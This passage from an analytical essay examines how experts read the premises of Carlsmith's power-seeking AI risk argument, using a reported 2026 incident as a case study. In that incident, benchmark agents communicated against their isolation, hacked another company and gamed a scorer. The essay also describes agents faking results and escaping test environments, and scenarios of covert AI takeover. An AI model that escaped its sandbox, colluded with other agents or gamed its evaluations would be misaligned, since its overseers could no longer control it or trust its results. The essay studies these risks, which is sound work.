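Taken literally, the practical standard is also very strict, because a single lapse on a single input fails it, even if the lapse isn't serious. In a footnote, Carlsmith gives Garfinkel's example of a robot policeman that pins down the wrong person but otherwise does as it is told. He accepts that some misaligned power-seeking is harmless in this way and declines to narrow the term further. A reviewer who applies the definition literally will think practically PS-aligned systems are extremely hard to build, while one who takes "misaligned"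 to mean dangerous will think they are easier to build and will probably give the premise a lower probability.

Carlsmith uses different terms in the later essay *Giving AIs safe motivations*. His aim there is to prevent "rogue behavior" even on "dangerous inputs", meaning situations where going rogue successfully is a genuine option. A system that behaves well only because it never gets the chance to do otherwise could meet the practical standard of 2021 without showing that its motivations would keep it from going rogue on a dangerous input. An expert who knows both sets of terms would have to be careful to answer using the right one.

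### Readings of "much harder"

People often shorten the third premise to "alignment is hard", which leaves out the comparison with unsafe but attractive systems and has at least three readings:

- **Some system is misaligned.** At least one APS system somewhere will be PS-misaligned.
- **A typical system is misaligned.** Any given deployed APS system probably will be.
- **Alignment costs much more.** Making a system safe takes far more time, money or skill than making an attractive unsafe one.

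Suppose that companies deploy 100 APS systems, each with an independent 3% chance of being PS-misaligned. The probability that at least one is misaligned is

1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

On the first reading, an expert who expects this future should give the premise about 95%. On the second, she should give it close to zero, because 97% of the systems are probably fine. On the third, she can't answer yet, because she doesn't know how much the companies spent to get the chance of failure down to 3%. They may have used a cheap, routine procedure or spent most of their research budget.

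The cost reading is closest to Carlsmith's words, while the matching claim in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* is closer to the first reading. The workshop participants combined the first reading with a weaker version of the second, taking the premise to mean that at least one APS system is misaligned and that any given deployed one has a reasonable chance of being misaligned. They thought this was the best way to make the whole argument deductively valid. They have a point, since the fact that safe systems are more expensive to build doesn't by itself imply that anyone builds an unsafe one. But Carlsmith's model doesn't need the third premise to guarantee the fourth, because the fourth has its own conditional probability, which can account for the chance that nobody deploys the unsafe systems.

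The premise also compares two difficulties, which is easy to overlook. Carlsmith says his 40% reflects uncertainty about both how hard practical PS-alignment is in absolute terms and how easily people could build a misaligned system that still looks attractive to deploy. Such a system might deceive its testers, its makers might overestimate their ability to control it, or competition might push them to deploy it despite known risks. Carlsmith also expects ordinary testing to expose many problems. If it exposes nearly all of them, attractive misaligned systems are hard to build too, and the premise can be false even though alignment is very difficult.

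Wallace suspects that understanding an AI system's goals is closely connected with knowing how to build an APS system at all. If he is right, nobody can build the unsafe version much sooner than the safe one, so the gap between them is small. He could reasonably agree that "alignment is hard", but he gave the actual premise a probability of 30%.

### The proposal to split the premise

Several workshop participants wanted to replace the premise with two, one on how likely people are to build misaligned APS systems and one on how difficult it is to build aligned ones. They thought separate answers would show more clearly how the difficulty of alignment affects deployment decisions. They also thought Carlsmith's model should be clearer about what happens when developers detect misalignment. If safety is expensive, developers who can tell that they haven't achieved it may hold the system back,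 but the outcome is much worse if they can't tell.

Another difficulty was that the single premise can be true even if aligned APS systems exist alongside misaligned ones, for instance where careful companies lead and reckless ones follow. Participants found it hard to estimate the later premises because they had to average over futures where aligned systems help defend people and futures without any aligned systems.

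With two variables, one can write

P(misaligned) = P(hard) × P(misaligned | hard) + P(easy) × P(misaligned | easy)

where "misaligned" means that people build at least one PS-misaligned APS system, and "easy" means that aligned systems are not much harder to build. The last term is missing from Carlsmith's chain, which only continues if the third premise is true. In his published exchange with Soares he mentioned "cases where alignment is easy but we mess up anyway" as a possible source of extra risk. Lifland made a related complaint, that the premises leave out systems that people deploy even though they are not superficially attractive.

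The split would solve only part of the problem. Someone either builds a misaligned system or doesn't, though it may be hard to verify which. But "difficult" is still a matter of degree, and experts would need to know whether to measure it in money, delay or lost performance.

### Which reviewers answered the same question

Open Philanthropy told Aschenbrenner in its review form that some of the claims were "imprecisely operationalized" and that it wanted only "a loose sense" of his view of them. That was sensible guidance for people giving rough probabilities, but it gave them little reason to work out how they were reading the claims.

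Thorstad and the anonymous software engineer were responding to the same wording and conditions when they gave estimates of 0.1% and 80%. Thorstad's estimate would be low on any of the three readings because he doubts that APS systems would generally tend to seek power. If he is right, few or none will be PS-misaligned, and preventing PS-misalignment will take little effort. Clearer wording for "much harder" would probably not have changed his estimate much.

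The engineer's figure depends more on the reading. The engineer gave alignment difficulty 80% but high-impact failures only 10%, trusting in warning shots. These estimates fit together well if "hard" means that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones, and people notice problems in time. They would also fit a future in which most deployed systems are misaligned in small ways that people keep correcting. The engineer also thought that improving AI capabilities might require better control over how AI systems make decisions. That should narrow the gap in difficulty between safe and unsafe systems, which makes 80% a little surprising on the first reading, but the engineer called this requirement only a possibility.

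Soares's 95% in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* should be compared with Carlsmith's 35%, not his 40%, because Soares used the three-premise version from Carlsmith's appendix, which doesn't assume strong incentives. The gap is therefore 60 percentage points instead of 55.

Soares also used his own concept of AI systems worth worrying about, which he wrote might explain some of the apparent disagreement. His concept covers systems capable of long, deep chains of reasoning, sufficient for things like designing dangerous nanotechnology. He puts less weight than Carlsmith on strategic awareness, and "AI" suggests to him something more like an alien mind than an extension of a human's will. Carlsmith replied that he wouldn't want to build that last feature into the definition, because he wants to leave open whether the systems will turn out aligned. A definition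 that requires it excludes some of the safest systems, which makes 95% easier to reach. Carlsmith wasn't sure that much depended on this.

A difference in definitions probably doesn't explain most of the gap between Soares's and Carlsmith's estimates. Soares suspected that Carlsmith had a separate category of advanced systems that defer to humans and so aren't agentic planners. Carlsmith answered that a perfect butler makes plans with strategic awareness, so a deferential system can be an APS system. They still disagree about whether anyone can build one. Soares thinks that making a system "deferential all the way down" would take a mastery of AI internals that humanity is nowhere near. Because this belief is about the technology, he would give a high estimate under Carlsmith's definition too.

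The anonymous computer scientist left the estimate blank. We can't infer from this whether their estimate would have been high or low, or how they read the terms, so the comparison has to exclude the blank answer.

### The July 2026 break-in as a test case

The break-in at Hugging Face shows how the definitions apply to a real event. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a hacking benchmark and meant them to work in isolation. Roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and the attack grew out of their exchanges. Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible to complete, and they looked for a general way to get a passing score anyway.

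METR found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was out of scope, and that their main aim seemed to be understanding the scorer, not stealing the answers. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts that showed the agents' reasoning as well as their behaviour. But there was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents they described as often unreliable, which is a reason for some caution about the motive.

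| Description in Carlsmith's terms | Does it fit? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unintended behaviour | Yes | OpenAI wanted the agents to hack test targets, not another company |
| Misaligned behaviour | Probably | The agents competently pursued a passing score by means they knew were out of scope |
| Misaligned power-seeking | Yes, if the behaviour was misaligned | His examples include hacking, gaining unauthorised information and coordinating illicitly with other AI systems |
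| Failure of full PS-alignment | Yes, on the same condition | One physically possible input is enough |
| Failure of practical PS-alignment, counting every input received | Yes, on the same condition | The agents did receive the inputs |
| Failure of practical PS-alignment "if deployed" | Unclear | The agents were in an evaluation |

The "probably" depends on what counts as a problem with objectives. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) says that current systems try to appear to have performed well, possibly at the expense of other objectives, which resembles what the agents did. The essay speculates that most of this behavior comes from a jumble of motivations that worked in training, and doubts that it amounts to coherent misaligned goals or intentional sabotage. Carlsmith's definition doesn't require a single coherent goal, so the attack can count as misaligned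 under it even if the essay is right. An expert who thinks misalignment means having a hostile plan would say the agents were just cheating on a test.

The last row matters most for the third premise, which concerns the inputs that systems would receive if deployed. Carlsmith treats deployment as the point where a system leaves testing and gains real-world influence, and he uses the term "unintentional deployment" for a system that breaks out of testing and gains influence anyway. If the attack counts as unintentional deployment, the agents misbehaved on inputs the premise covers. If it doesn't, the incident is only indirect evidence about whether the same models would do something similar when deployed to ordinary customers.

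Carlsmith's definition of an input also complicates the case, because it covers only information that arrives through channels the designers intended. Many of the agents joined after reading messages from other agents, which OpenAI had never meant them to receive. They read these messages through software that OpenAI had provided for another purpose, so one could argue either way about whether the messages count as inputs. Carlsmith mentions such edge cases in a footnote and sets them aside.

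Suppose an expert accepts that these were APS systems and that the attack was misaligned power-seeking. If she reads the third premise as "some system is misaligned", she should now put it near 100%. If she reads it as "a typical system is misaligned", she has to decide what counts as one system. If each agent counts separately, the 700 or so that joined the attack were at most a few percent of those launched. If each underlying model counts as one system, a few hundred bad runs are enough to make that model misaligned. If she reads the premise as a claim about cost, she has learned less, because the incident doesn't show how much it would have cost OpenAI to build agents that stayed within bounds.

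### Incident counts and "loss of control"

Organisations that track incidents often use broader categories than Carlsmith's. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. In Carlsmith's terms, breaking out of a test environment is a standard example of power-seeking, while faking a result may only be gaming a test. Acting against a user's intentions might be neither, if the designers wanted the system to refuse the user's request. The 44 cases are a useful count of incidents that deserve investigation, not of PS-misaligned systems.

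*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, defines misalignment by behaviour, and adds that the cases it describes don't mean that deployed models have malicious objectives. This definition is useful to policymakers because behaviour is easier to observe than objectives. But a purely behavioural test makes it harder to exclude the share-buying program, which also behaves in ways its designers didn't want.

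"Loss of control" has an even wider range of meanings. In July, OpenAI's agents spent days doing things that the company hadn't authorised, and many people would call that a loss of control. Carlsmith uses similar words for something far larger when he writes of humanity "permanently disempowered by AI systems we've lost control over", though even there the disempowerment is a further event beyond losing control of the systems. An expert asked for the probability of "loss of control" by 2070 could therefore say 100% if she counts incidents like OpenAI's, which have already happened, or 5% if she is thinking of the end of human self-government.

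## What counts as a high-impact failure

Only the fourth of the six premises in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* includes a sum of money. It describes "high-impact" failures, in brackets, as "say, collectively causing >$1 trillion 2021-dollars of damage". Using 2021 dollars keeps inflation from lowering the threshold. But the word "say" makes the figure an example, so one expert may treat it as a strict cut-off and another as a rough indication of scale.

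For comparison, Carlsmith puts the cost of Hurricane Katrina at about $160 billion, the Chernobyl nuclear accident at about $770 billion, and Covid-19 at about $16 trillion in the United States alone. Covid didn't destroy buildings, so its figure must consist mostly of other losses, such as lost output, illness and deaths. An expert who takes Covid as her guide will count such losses for AI as well, but one who thinks of Katrina may count mainly property damage, and AI systems would then have to do much more harm before her total reached $1 trillion.

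### What the trillion dollars includes

Whether a failure counts as high-impact depends heavily on the dollar value assigned to each death. At $10 million per death, an AI system that kills 100,000 people reaches the threshold without damaging any property. At $1 million, it would have to kill a million people. If only property damage counts, the premise might still be false even if an engineered disease killed far more than a million people.

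Participants in the 2023 workshop on Carlsmith's model asked whether spending on mitigation and defence belongs in the total. Suppose an AI system has hidden so many copies of itself that people can remove it only through what Carlsmith calls a technological "reset", such as shutting down the internet. The system may have stolen very little, but the shutdown could cost more than a trillion dollars. An expert who includes that cost will say the premise came true, while one who counts only what the system itself did will say that people prevented a high-impact failure.

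Overreaction is a similar case. Carlsmith mentions that nuclear accidents contributed to large cuts in nuclear power in countries like the US, and thinks the cuts plausibly did more harm than good. If a minor AI failure led governments to ban useful AI systems, experts would have to decide whether the lost benefits count as damage from the failure.

The word "collectively" means that harms from different systems add up, but the premise sets no period for adding them apart from the 2070 deadline. If misaligned systems stole $25 billion a year from 2030 onwards, they would have taken $1 trillion by 2070, even if banks and police coped well enough throughout. An economist might also leave out most of that trillion, because theft moves money without destroying it.

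Setting the trillion-dollar threshold in 2021 dollars doesn't correct for economic growth. If AI makes the world economy ten times larger, a trillion-dollar loss will be a tenth as large a share of it, and failures that reach the threshold will probably be more common and less alarming.

### Takeovers with little visible damage

The workshop participants also found it unnatural to treat a trillion dollars of damage as an intermediate stage in some of the takeovers they discussed. One was a covert coup that an AI system carries out mostly through manipulation and economic pressure. Another was a lawful takeover, in which people keep delegating more to an AI system. Neither system has to destroy anything, and the economy might grow every year until people discovered that they were no longer in charge. Carlsmith notes that a misaligned system could rely heavily on peaceful routes to power, such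 as selling valuable goods and services.

An expert who expects this kind of takeover can count the loss of control itself as more than a trillion dollars of damage, in which case the fourth and fifth premises come true together. Or she can decide that the takeover does no such damage and give the fourth premise a low probability, which lowers her overall estimate even though she is just as worried as before. Carlsmith's extra percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit the premises would cover some of this risk, but not nearly enough if she thinks a quiet takeover is the most likely kind.

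The threshold also fits badly with very sudden takeovers. According to a summary in the Alignment Newsletter, Soares doesn't expect misaligned AI systems to cause trillions of dollars of damage without causing an existential catastrophe, because he thinks the range of capabilities that would allow only the damage is too narrow. For him, the fourth premise and the ones after it describe almost the same event, which may be why he gave a single probability for all of them.

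More exact accounting wouldn't solve this problem. Even if Carlsmith had specified the dollar value of a death, the treatment of defensive spending and the period for adding up losses, the covert coup could still fall below the threshold and forty years of petty theft could exceed it. His argument at this point seems to depend on whether misaligned systems gain power that people fail to take back in time. Damage is easier to measure than power and will often accompany it, so it is a reasonable substitute for someone who expects takeovers to be violent and gradual, but a poor one for someone who expects them to be peaceful or sudden.

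### Harm that people cause with AI

The fourth premise excludes damage that people do with an obedient AI system, but harm that people take part in can still count. Carlsmith suggests that a misaligned system might pay people to do illegal work, deceive or blackmail them, or increase the power of dictators and terrorists. From the outside, a terrorist group that an AI system has persuaded to attack looks much like one that asked an AI system for help with its own plan, so investigators would have to find out whose plan it was to classify the damage.

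The anonymous computer scientist pointed out that warning shots might come from human misuse. If so, misuse affects the probability of the fourth premise even though its damage doesn't count towards the trillion. After a terrible attack by people using AI, governments might restrict systems that would otherwise have sought power. An expert who ignores misuse because the premise excludes it will miss a reason to lower her estimate.

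Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had to consider AI catastrophes in general, and some interpreted this broadly. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, quotes teams' reasons for their forecasts. One team worried that overconfident armed forces would use AI in strategic planning and so make nuclear war more likely. Another imagined a military computer virus that passes a test of its ability to start a nuclear war, and then starts one without its makers' knowledge. That virus might well be misaligned in Carlsmith's sense, but the armed forces in the first example could blunder into war with an AI system that did exactly what they wanted. The tournament had a separate question on nuclear catastrophe, so a forecaster could have had the same war in mind when answering both.

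### Other thresholds for catastrophe

In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humans within five years. American state laws set a much lower threshold. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, concerns the risk that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage. The New York State Senate's bill amending New York's RAISE Act uses the same two figures. Enforcement of the RAISE Act starts in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

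| Threshold | Harm required | Period | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's fourth premise | More than $1 trillion of damage, in 2021 dollars | Total by 2070 | Deployed APS systems seek power in misaligned ways |
| Tournament's AI catastrophe | More than 10% of humans die | Five years | AI causes the deaths |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage or loss | A single incident | A model materially contributes through listed kinds of conduct, including expert-level assistance |
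| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Same as California | A single incident | A model materially contributes through listed kinds of conduct, including expert-level help with weapons |

The New York law covers both misuse and misalignment. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley, describes the conduct that counts. A model might give someone expert-level help in creating a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, which Carlsmith would normally class as misuse. It might carry out a cyberattack without human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault or theft if a human did it. It might also evade the control of its developer or user in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". That last condition is partly circular, because the law uses it to define "catastrophic risk".

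The legal figures shouldn't be read as a considered exchange rate between lives and money. An earlier draft of the California bill set the threshold at 100 people, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A later Assembly analysis gives 50, with the billion dollars unchanged. If lawmakers had derived one figure from the other, they would have doubled the implied value of each person from $10 million to $20 million between drafts. They more likely chose the two numbers separately. They also replaced "damage to rights in money or property" with "damage to, or loss of, property", so the billion dollars may not cover quite the same losses in both versions.

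We can't compare the probabilities people give for different rows of the table by threshold alone. Suppose terrorists use an obedient AI system to design a plague that kills a billion people within a year. A forecaster could count this as an AI catastrophe in the tournament, but Carlsmith's fourth premise excludes it. Now suppose misaligned systems wreck $2 trillion of infrastructure while seizing control of it, and nobody dies. This satisfies Carlsmith's premise but isn't a catastrophe under the tournament's definition. Because each event can occur without the other, the probability of one sets no upper or lower limit on the probability of the other.

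Hadshar's overview nevertheless puts a figure of about 14% from Carlsmith, which a footnote explains is the probability of his fourth premise after allowing for the first three, beside the tournament's forecasts of catastrophe. The tournament's AI experts gave 12% and its superforecasters 2.13%, but those forecasts are for mass death by 2100, while Carlsmith's figure is for a trillion dollars of damage by 2070. He could think the deaths of 10% of humanity much less likely than either group does and still give 14% for the damage. A Metaculus forecast of 3.99% in the same part of the overview is a better comparison with the tournament's forecasts, because it is for an AI failure that reduces the human population by more than 10% by 2100.

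### The reviewers' range from 10% to 95%

The anonymous software engineer gave the fourth premise 10% and Wallace gave it 95%. Carlsmith's summaries of the reviews mention several complaints about unclear terms, but none about the dollar figure. The reviewers may still have counted different losses, since someone who reads a phrase in an unusual way may not notice that it's unclear. But the reviewers' reasons mostly concern whether people would notice and correct problems.

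Carlsmith's own reasons for 65% are similar. He expects a good number of warning shots before any really damaging failure, so the premise requires that people respond to them inadequately. He also thinks companies and governments will have strong incentives to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes, and that some misaligned systems may be too limited to cause them. But he expects many organisations, some of them reckless, to have access to these systems, and he is pessimistic about international coordination. He warns that people may fix only the behaviour they can see. Penalising a system for lying, for example, may teach it to avoid only the lies its trainers would catch.

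The engineer disagrees with Carlsmith partly about how many organisations will be able to build APS systems. Carlsmith compares the problem to climate change, where decades of warnings haven't been enough. The engineer found this misleading because far more people and companies can emit greenhouse gases than will be able to build these systems. If only a few organisations can build them, governments should find it easier to make all of them respond to a warning. Evidence about the cost of building such systems would help settle this.

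Wallace's 95% is harder to explain, because Carlsmith's summary of his review gives no reason specific to this premise. Wallace gave only a 30% chance that alignment is difficult, but he had to assume that it is when he estimated the fourth premise. He may have thought that people will probably learn to control AI systems' goals, but that serious failures are almost certain if they don't. This is a guess, though it fits his other answers.

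People also use "warning shot" to mean different things, which may add to the confusion. Carlsmith means misaligned power-seeking that people catch and correct in comparatively weak systems. Soares doubts that warning shots will happen, but he means ones that cause trillions of dollars of damage, which would already satisfy the fourth premise. He could therefore agree with Carlsmith that small warnings are likely. They would still disagree about what happens next, because Soares expects people to keep deploying risky systems even after a large warning. He compares this to gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous and which countries didn't ban after Covid. Nanda, another reviewer, wanted Carlsmith to make warning shots a separate variable.

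The position of the threshold also affects where an expert's optimism appears in her answers. Aschenbrenner thought that correction would be relatively easy in most circumstances, but he gave the fourth premise 65%, the same as Carlsmith, and the fifth only 20%. The engineer gave the fourth premise 10% and the fifth 90%. Aschenbrenner apparently expects much of the successful correction to come after the first trillion dollars of damage, while the engineer expects it to come before. Multiplying each person's two answers gives the probability that misaligned systems permanently disempower humanity, assuming the first three premises are true:

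- Aschenbrenner: 65% × 20% = 13%
- Software engineer: 10% × 90% = 9%
- Wallace: 95% × 75% ≈ 71%

Aschenbrenner and the engineer are 55 percentage points apart on the fourth premise but only four points apart on the two premises together. Much of their disagreement is about whether people will regain control before or after the damage reaches a trillion dollars. Wallace's combined estimate is still far above both of theirs, so where the threshold is set can't explain most of his disagreement with the engineer.

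## What counts as permanent disempowerment and as an existential catastrophe

Carlsmith's fifth premise is that misaligned power-seeking will permanently disempower roughly all of humanity. Unlike the fourth premise, which specifies a trillion dollars of damage, it sets no numerical threshold, so readers have to decide who loses power, how much they lose, and what would make the loss permanent. The sixth premise is that this disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, so an expert's estimate for it depends partly on which outcomes she counted as disempowerment.

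In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Aschenbrenner (2021) says that his 20% for disempowerment mostly counts cases that would be catastrophic and leaves out those in which the systems in charge are only subtly misaligned. He says he would have given the sixth premise less than 50% if he had included the subtle cases.

Suppose an expert assigns 20% to a disastrous loss of power and another 20% to a mild one. If "disempowerment" covers only the disastrous kind, she gives it a 20% chance of happening and a 100% chance of being an existential catastrophe if it does. If the word covers both kinds, those figures become 40% and 50%. The overall probability of catastrophe is 20% on either reading, but she looks more pessimistic about disempowerment on the wider one, even though her beliefs are the same.

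### Who loses power, and for how long

In his review, Aschenbrenner considers whether one AI system could take over the world. He argues that China and Amazon are powerful and not very aligned with humanity's goals, but that rivals and institutions keep them in check, and he expects the same for AI systems. Carlsmith replied that the fifth premise doesn't require a single winner. He imagined many powerful systems, each trying to maximise clicks on a different website and each strong enough to resist the others. None of them rules the world, but people have as little say in what happens as chimpanzees do today. An expert who pictures a single ruler will leave out futures like this one. But Aschenbrenner is also optimistic because he expects people to stay competitive with the help of narrower AI systems and control over computing power.

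The words "roughly all" allow for a few people keeping their power. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* instead uses "permanent human disempowerment", which could mean that nobody keeps any. A commenter on *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* describes a dictatorship that AI keeps stable, with all political power held by one immortal human. Nearly everyone in that scenario is powerless, but if the AI systems do what the dictator wants, no misaligned system has seized power and Carlsmith's premise is false.

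People might also lose only some of their power. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith briefly considers futures where people can't dislodge a misaligned system and instead agree to share power with it. He distinguishes this from losing power entirely, although he thinks the situation would be dire and might not last. Someone who defines disempowerment as humanity no longer being the dominant party would include these futures.

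Permanence is hard to judge by a 2070 deadline. If AI systems took control in 2065, people in 2070 would know they had lost it but could only guess whether their descendants would get it back. The commenter makes a similar point about the dictatorship, where the chance of recovery depends on one person's psychology. Thorstad gave disempowerment only 0.5%. Carlsmith's summary lists him as sceptical of "permanent disempowerment", which could mean he doubts that people would lose power or that the loss would last.

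The deadline also means that an unfinished struggle counts as a good result. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Lifland objects that the premises concern avoiding catastrophe rather than reaching a state where it is extremely unlikely. If misaligned systems are gaining ground in 2070 but people are still holding out, the fifth premise is false even though people are still in danger. Lifland thinks this framing may lower estimates.

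### Definitions of existential catastrophe

Carlsmith loosely follows the philosopher Toby Ord, who defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Nick Bostrom's older definition covers the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and any permanent, drastic loss of its potential for desirable development. All three definitions concern the long-run future, so a disaster that kills a billion people isn't an existential catastrophe if civilisation fully recovers.

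The definitions differ more over whose future matters. Ord includes in "humanity" any new kinds of moral agents that we create, and Bostrom's wording could cover AI systems without such a provision. Carlsmith's report refers to "human civilization", but the form that Aschenbrenner filled in refers to "earth-originating civilization". A civilisation run by AI systems would originate on Earth but would not obviously be human. Under the form's wording, a reviewer who expected such a civilisation to be valuable could therefore more easily deny that a catastrophe had occurred.

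Ord also deliberately leaves open how to measure potential, and Carlsmith explains in a footnote why this is hard. If potential is measured by the best future still open to us, a takeover by a totalitarian regime or a group of AI systems might not reduce it at all, because they could always choose to create a wonderful future, however unlikely that is. Using the expected value of the future instead would mean that merely learning the universe is smaller than we thought could be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith doesn't resolve this and invites readers to substitute their own preferred definition. Two reviewers who did so could have estimated the probability of different events without either being mistaken.

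### Extinction and survival under AI rule

Extinction is the simplest case for the fifth premise, because it leaves no one to regain power. Carlsmith lists it among the ways misaligned systems might disempower humans. Mass death is less clear-cut. If AI systems killed 60% of humanity and the survivors then defeated them, the disempowerment wouldn't have been permanent.

Nearly everyone would call extinction an existential catastrophe, but Ord's definition leaves some room to disagree. If the AI systems that replaced us were moral agents and built a flourishing civilisation, someone could argue that humanity's potential, in his broad sense of "humanity", had survived.

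If AI systems took permanent control through misaligned power-seeking but kept people healthy, rich and entertained, the fifth premise would be true. Whether the sixth would also be true depends on how much it matters that people make their own decisions, and on what the systems do with the resources they don't spend on people. Carlsmith mentions several reasons for optimism, such as that the systems might be happy themselves or partly share our values. He isn't convinced that intelligent systems will all discover the right values, and points out that a program built to lose at chess won't start trying to win as it becomes more intelligent.

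### Power that people hand over

Carlsmith means the sixth premise to cover only "unintentional" disempowerment. He thinks sharing power with AI systems may turn out to be right, especially if they are conscious and cooperative, but he wants people to choose it deliberately and with full knowledge. His argument therefore doesn't cover a free and informed handover, even if it later goes badly.

Real handovers would probably be harder to classify. A company might delegate its decisions to AI systems only because its competitors do, or one country's leaders might hand over power that affects everybody. Carlsmith imagines superintelligent chimpanzees that can design vaccines and win elections, and that people use despite knowing they will take power if they get a good opportunity. In his reply to Aschenbrenner, he says the chimpanzees could end up with a lot of power without deceiving anyone,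 because they are so useful. An expert could call this voluntary, since people chose to use them at every step, or unintentional, since nobody wanted the final result. Levinstein, another reviewer, wanted Carlsmith to pay more attention to the possibility that people give AI systems power voluntarily.

### Gradual loss of influence

People might also lose their influence without any AI system seeking power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures mostly serve people because they depend on people. Firms need workers, who spend their wages on things they want, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems can do this work better and more cheaply, firms and governments that keep relying on people will fall behind those that don't. As that dependence disappears, institutions have much less reason to look after people, and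 voting and consumer choice lose their influence. The paper compares this to states that live on oil revenue, which rely less on taxes and can more easily ignore their citizens.

All of this could happen while each AI system does what its owner asks. The process would then involve no misaligned power-seeking, so it wouldn't count towards Carlsmith's fourth or fifth premise, however likely an expert thinks it is.

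Kulveit and colleagues call people disempowered when they can't "meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". They distinguish relative disempowerment, where people may be richer than ever but control a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, where people struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. They consider even relative disempowerment an enormous loss of human potential if nearly all economic activity ends up serving goals that are irrelevant to people. They are less sure about culture, and say it is "not obviously bad in and of itself" if AI systems make most of what people watch and read while human art flourishes.

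Other researchers use similar labels for different outcomes. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as an accumulation of smaller disruptions that weakens society until some critical event triggers a catastrophe. In its example, people lose their jobs and can't afford to survive. An expert thinking of this scenario is estimating the probability of a collapse, while one thinking of relative disempowerment may be picturing an economic boom.

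The main objection to gradual scenarios is that they are implausible. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that they rely too heavily on the momentum of technology, with feedback loops that only make things worse and a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička expects AI to provoke political movements and serious conflict, which could slow the trend, reverse it or change its direction unexpectedly.

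This is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice the problem and coordinate to stop it. They reply that companies would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, and that states could use AI to predict and suppress unrest. But strikes work while firms still need workers, so people who resist early have far more leverage than people who wait. If Jedlička is right, gradual disempowerment is less likely to happen and less likely to be permanent, but the disagreement is about how societies behave, not what "disempowerment" means.

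### Facts and values in the sixth premise

To estimate the sixth premise, an expert has to predict what the AI systems in charge would do and then judge how bad that would be. Suppose, for simplicity, that their goals are either alien to us or close to human ones. Then

P(catastrophe) = P(alien) × P(catastrophe | alien) + P(close) × P(catastrophe | close)

where every probability assumes that humanity has already been disempowered. Consider three experts who all think that close goals would be fine:

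- The first expects alien goals with 90% probability and is certain that they would be catastrophic. Her answer is 90%.
- The second makes the same prediction but thinks there is an even chance that the alien goals are as worthwhile as ours. His answer is 45%.
- The third agrees with the first about ethics but expects alien goals with only 45% probability. Her answer is also 45%.

The last two experts give the same number, so nobody could tell from their answers alone that one disagrees with the first expert about ethics and the other about how AI systems will turn out.

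Aschenbrenner disagrees with Carlsmith on two points. First, he expects only subtle misalignment, because people would fight hard against a system with terrible goals and probably win. His example is a system that maximises GDP, properly understood, and neglects opera. He compares the likely result to a party you dislike winning an election. Second, he hopes AI systems will have better values than ours, since evolution, a crude process, still gave humans a sophisticated morality. For this second reason, he applies "a 50% haircut" to the probability of catastrophe.

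The discount alone would bring him to about his final answer of 50%, which suggests that his answer rests mostly on the argument about values. That would also fit with his leaving most of the subtle cases out of the fifth premise. But if the 50% includes a further allowance for subtle misalignment, he has discounted for it twice, and his overall estimate of 0.5% is too low by his own reasoning, though by a factor of two at most.

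Carlsmith answered both arguments. He thinks that in most futures where the first five premises are true, people want to stop the takeover and can't. He also thinks the right values for us to pursue are closely tied to what humans happen to care about, so a system that learned to maximise clicks is unlikely to share them. He suggested that Aschenbrenner may be more pessimistic about where human civilisation is heading anyway, in which case less would be lost by handing the future to AI systems.

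Tarsney raises a more purely ethical doubt, that perhaps people should have handed over the power anyway, so more evidence about how takeovers happen wouldn't settle whether he is right.

The anonymous computer scientist's answer of far below 0.1% probably doesn't reflect a disagreement of this kind. The other nine reviewers who gave a figure gave answers from 50% to 98%, with a median of 90%. Including the computer scientist raises the ratio of the highest answer to the lowest from about 2 to more than 980. The computer scientist most likely ignored the condition. However, the same reviewer gave high-impact failures more than 80% after giving incentives only 50%, which suggests some attention to the conditions earlier on. The reviewer may instead have taken "existential catastrophe" to mean extinction and expected AI systems in control to leave at least some people alive. Either way, the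 figure isn't good evidence that the reviewer thinks permanent disempowerment would be acceptable.

### The superforecasters' 5% and 40%

By May 2023, the superforecasters' medians were 5% for disempowerment (the fifth premise) and 40% for catastrophe (the sixth), compared with Carlsmith's 40% and 95%. A stricter reading of disempowerment can't fully explain why the superforecasters were lower on both. It should lower the estimate for the fifth premise but raise the estimate for the sixth, because only the worst outcomes would still count as disempowerment.

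The superforecasters may also have had a narrower idea of existential catastrophe. Or they may have understood both terms as Carlsmith did, but had more faith in people's ability to regain control and been less troubled by AI systems running the world. The medians fit all of these explanations, so they don't show that definitions caused the gap. The drop in the sixth premise from 76.5% in the first round to 40% doesn't show this either, because some additional superforecasters had joined by then and the original ones could have changed their minds about the facts, the ethics or the wording.

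### One person's probabilities of doom

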